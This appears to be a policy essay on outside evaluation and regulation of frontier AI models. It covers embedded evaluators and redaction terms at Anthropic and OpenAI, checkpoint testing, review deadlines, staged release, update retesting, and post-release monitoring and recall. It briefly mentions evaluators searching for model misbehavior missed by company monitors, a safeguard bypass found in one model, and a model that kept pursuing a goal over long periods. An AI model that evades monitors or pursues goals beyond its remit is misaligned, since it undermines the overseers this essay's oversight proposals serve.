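In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outside evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

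Anthropic soon used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions had happened, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret even the full evidence, and outside readers see much less of it.

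OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced work with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for results during training. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It is now sending six people for four months to examine training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

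The terms are tighter than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists its own:

- OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say if these affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
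- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

The terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the current arrangement falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak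 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Embedding assessors with the developer largely solves the problem of time, because they can work for months while the developer builds the model. But Transluce's ban on publishing about internal-only models hides what happens before release, when a developer can use a model without any outside review. METR and Apollo can also only report what they find, so redactions harm the public more than secrecy does at the FDA. The FDA keeps many company secrets too, but it can act on what it sees, for example by stopping a trial. Secrecy in AI testing would matter less if the government received the full reports and could pause a model's internal use.

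Evidence from AI indicates that developers will grant this access and that it produces findings. Whether it makes models safer is unknown, since the first of these assessments is only a month old.

### Rolling review

The closest AI equivalent to rolling review is to start testing on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it also said that testers of o3 received both early checkpoints and the versions it was preparing to launch.

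Suppose thorough testing takes four weeks. If testers do three weeks of that work on an earlier checkpoint, the finished model waits only one week for the last checks. The frontier would move by about 5 percent during that week, compared with 19 percent over four weeks. The testers would do the same amount of work, though some of their early results might not apply to the finished model.

The main problem is that early results may not apply to the final version. The late change to GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested was an improvement, but another late change could remove a safeguard. So testers should repeat the most important tests on the final version, and developers should tell them what has changed.

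Evidence from drug approval supports rolling review as a way to save time without lowering the standard. Rolling review is already common in AI testing, but nobody has measured how often test results from a checkpoint hold for the finished model. Developers could measure this cheaply by running the same tests on both.

### Deadlines, and what happens on the last day

Deadlines for drug review make reviewers act sooner, but they may also cause rushed approvals. AI testers already run out of time even though no law sets them a deadline, and a short legal deadline would not by itself solve that problem.

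But a deadline may be legally necessary. Mark and Scher expect that courts could treat a license for AI models as a restriction on speech, because the text a person produces with a model may count as that person's speech. US courts generally allow licensing of speech only if the scheme has clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and requires the government to justify a refusal. Courts do not require these safeguards for rules that cover only the "time, place, and manner" of speech and ignore its content. A test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon depends on content, so it might not qualify.

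The Supreme Court has not decided whether any of this protects AI, and Mark and Scher think weights themselves are probably not protected. They still advise lawmakers to plan for strong protection. If the 2026 review became compulsory in its current form, it would do badly against these requirements because its threshold is classified, its framework is unpublished, and the order does not require a decision by day 30.

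The regulator also has to update its own rules fast enough to keep up with AI. By Mark and Scher's figures, an ordinary new rule can spend up to 180 days in White House review and another 30 to 60 days open for public comment, or 180 days for comment if the rule is complex. They write that approval to collect new information from companies can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. In 208 days the frontier would advance by a factor of about 3.7. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. That would save time, but it would also reduce public scrutiny, which the secret framework already lacks.

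Lawmakers who set a deadline for AI safety review must also decide what happens if the reviewer misses it. Automatic approval, which American drug companies had until 1962, would protect AI developers from endless delay, but it would reward a developer that gave testers poor access until time ran out. If a missed deadline instead blocked release, reviewers could stop a model without ever giving a reason.

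For models that stay on the developer's computers, a reasonable compromise would be to allow release at the deadline unless the reviewer asks for one short extension. The reviewer would have to name the unfinished test and explain why it matters, and the developer could challenge the extension in court. For models with published weights, the default at the deadline should be no release, since publication cannot be undone. In both cases, the review period should start only when testers have working access to a version close to the final one. Otherwise, a slow shared connection could use up a week of a 30-day review.

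The drug studies support avoiding a hard cutoff, although the evidence that rushed approvals caused harm is disputed. The AI record shows that testers leave work unfinished. The choice of default is based on reasoning alone.

### Staged release

An early release to a few users can provide evidence that tests miss, as long as somebody collects it. France requires this collection for its early-access drugs. OpenAI describes a similar case with a model that could keep pursuing a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. During a limited, monitored deployment, staff found problems that earlier tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

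This is useful evidence about AI, but it is a company's account of its own success. Developers could make the practice more reliable by sending incident data from the limited release to an outside evaluator and waiting for a response before expanding access. GPT-6 Astra went from selected organizations to all paying users within days, which left little time to do either.

Limiting a release to a few users protects people less with AI than with drugs, because a single dangerous user, or someone who steals the model, may be able to harm many people. The choice of early users therefore matters more than their number. Cybersecurity defenders are sensible first users of a model that is good at hacking, since they can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. But officials who choose the users can also favor friends, as critics alleged about the FDA's priority vouchers. Publishing the selection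 criteria would help, as would setting a date when the limited phase ends unless new evidence justifies extending it.

### Lighter review of small updates

A full 30-day review of every update would overwhelm the testers and delay safety fixes. A developer that finds its model helps with biological weapons should be able to release a fix at once.

However, the size of an update is a poor guide to its risk, as SecureBio's two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra show. AISI more usefully suggests retesting after a significant change, such as a new tool, training for a specialized field, or a new way for customers to modify the model. It also suggests retesting when outside advances let people get more from an existing model, even if the developer hasn't changed it.

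Lighter review also creates a loophole, because a developer could split one big improvement into several small ones. Five updates that each raised a model's ability by 15 percent would together double it, though no single update looked important. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one that got a full review. A developer could release fixes and minor changes after a short set of standard tests, and would need a full review once the total change passed a limit.

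Evidence from AI supports retesting altered models. The rule about cumulative change is based only on reasoning, and it requires a good measure of a model's ability, which METR says is getting harder to obtain.

### Monitoring and recall

There is good evidence from drugs for monitoring after release, which caught the blood clots linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. There are similar cases in AI, such as the bypass Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5.

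A developer that runs its own model can watch how people use it, while a drug company mostly depends on doctors to report problems. The developer could find misuse within hours, but it controls the records and has a reason to withhold bad news. Drug companies often finish follow-up work late unless they face consequences for delay, so a developer that fails to report what it promised should lose the right to expand access further.

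Monitoring is much less useful if nobody can act on the results. Recalling a hosted model is technically easier than recalling almost any drug. Customers can also usually switch to an older model, whereas a patient whose drug is withdrawn may have no substitute.

Easy recall is also a danger because officials can order it on weak evidence, as they may have done with Fable 5 in June. A better law would let the government order a narrower step first, such as blocking one dangerous ability. The government would have to give written reasons and face a quick court hearing, where only the judge would see secret evidence if necessary. The June episode supports the technical part of this proposal, but the legal safeguards are based on reasoning from other areas of law.

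Neither monitoring nor recall works well once a model's weights are published, so most of the protection has to come before release. The August framework does the opposite by reviewing closed models and excluding open ones. If the government wants 30 days to examine a closed model, an open model with the same hacking abilities deserves at least as long a review. There are arguments for exempting open models, since researchers can inspect them freely and a US rule would not bind foreign developers.
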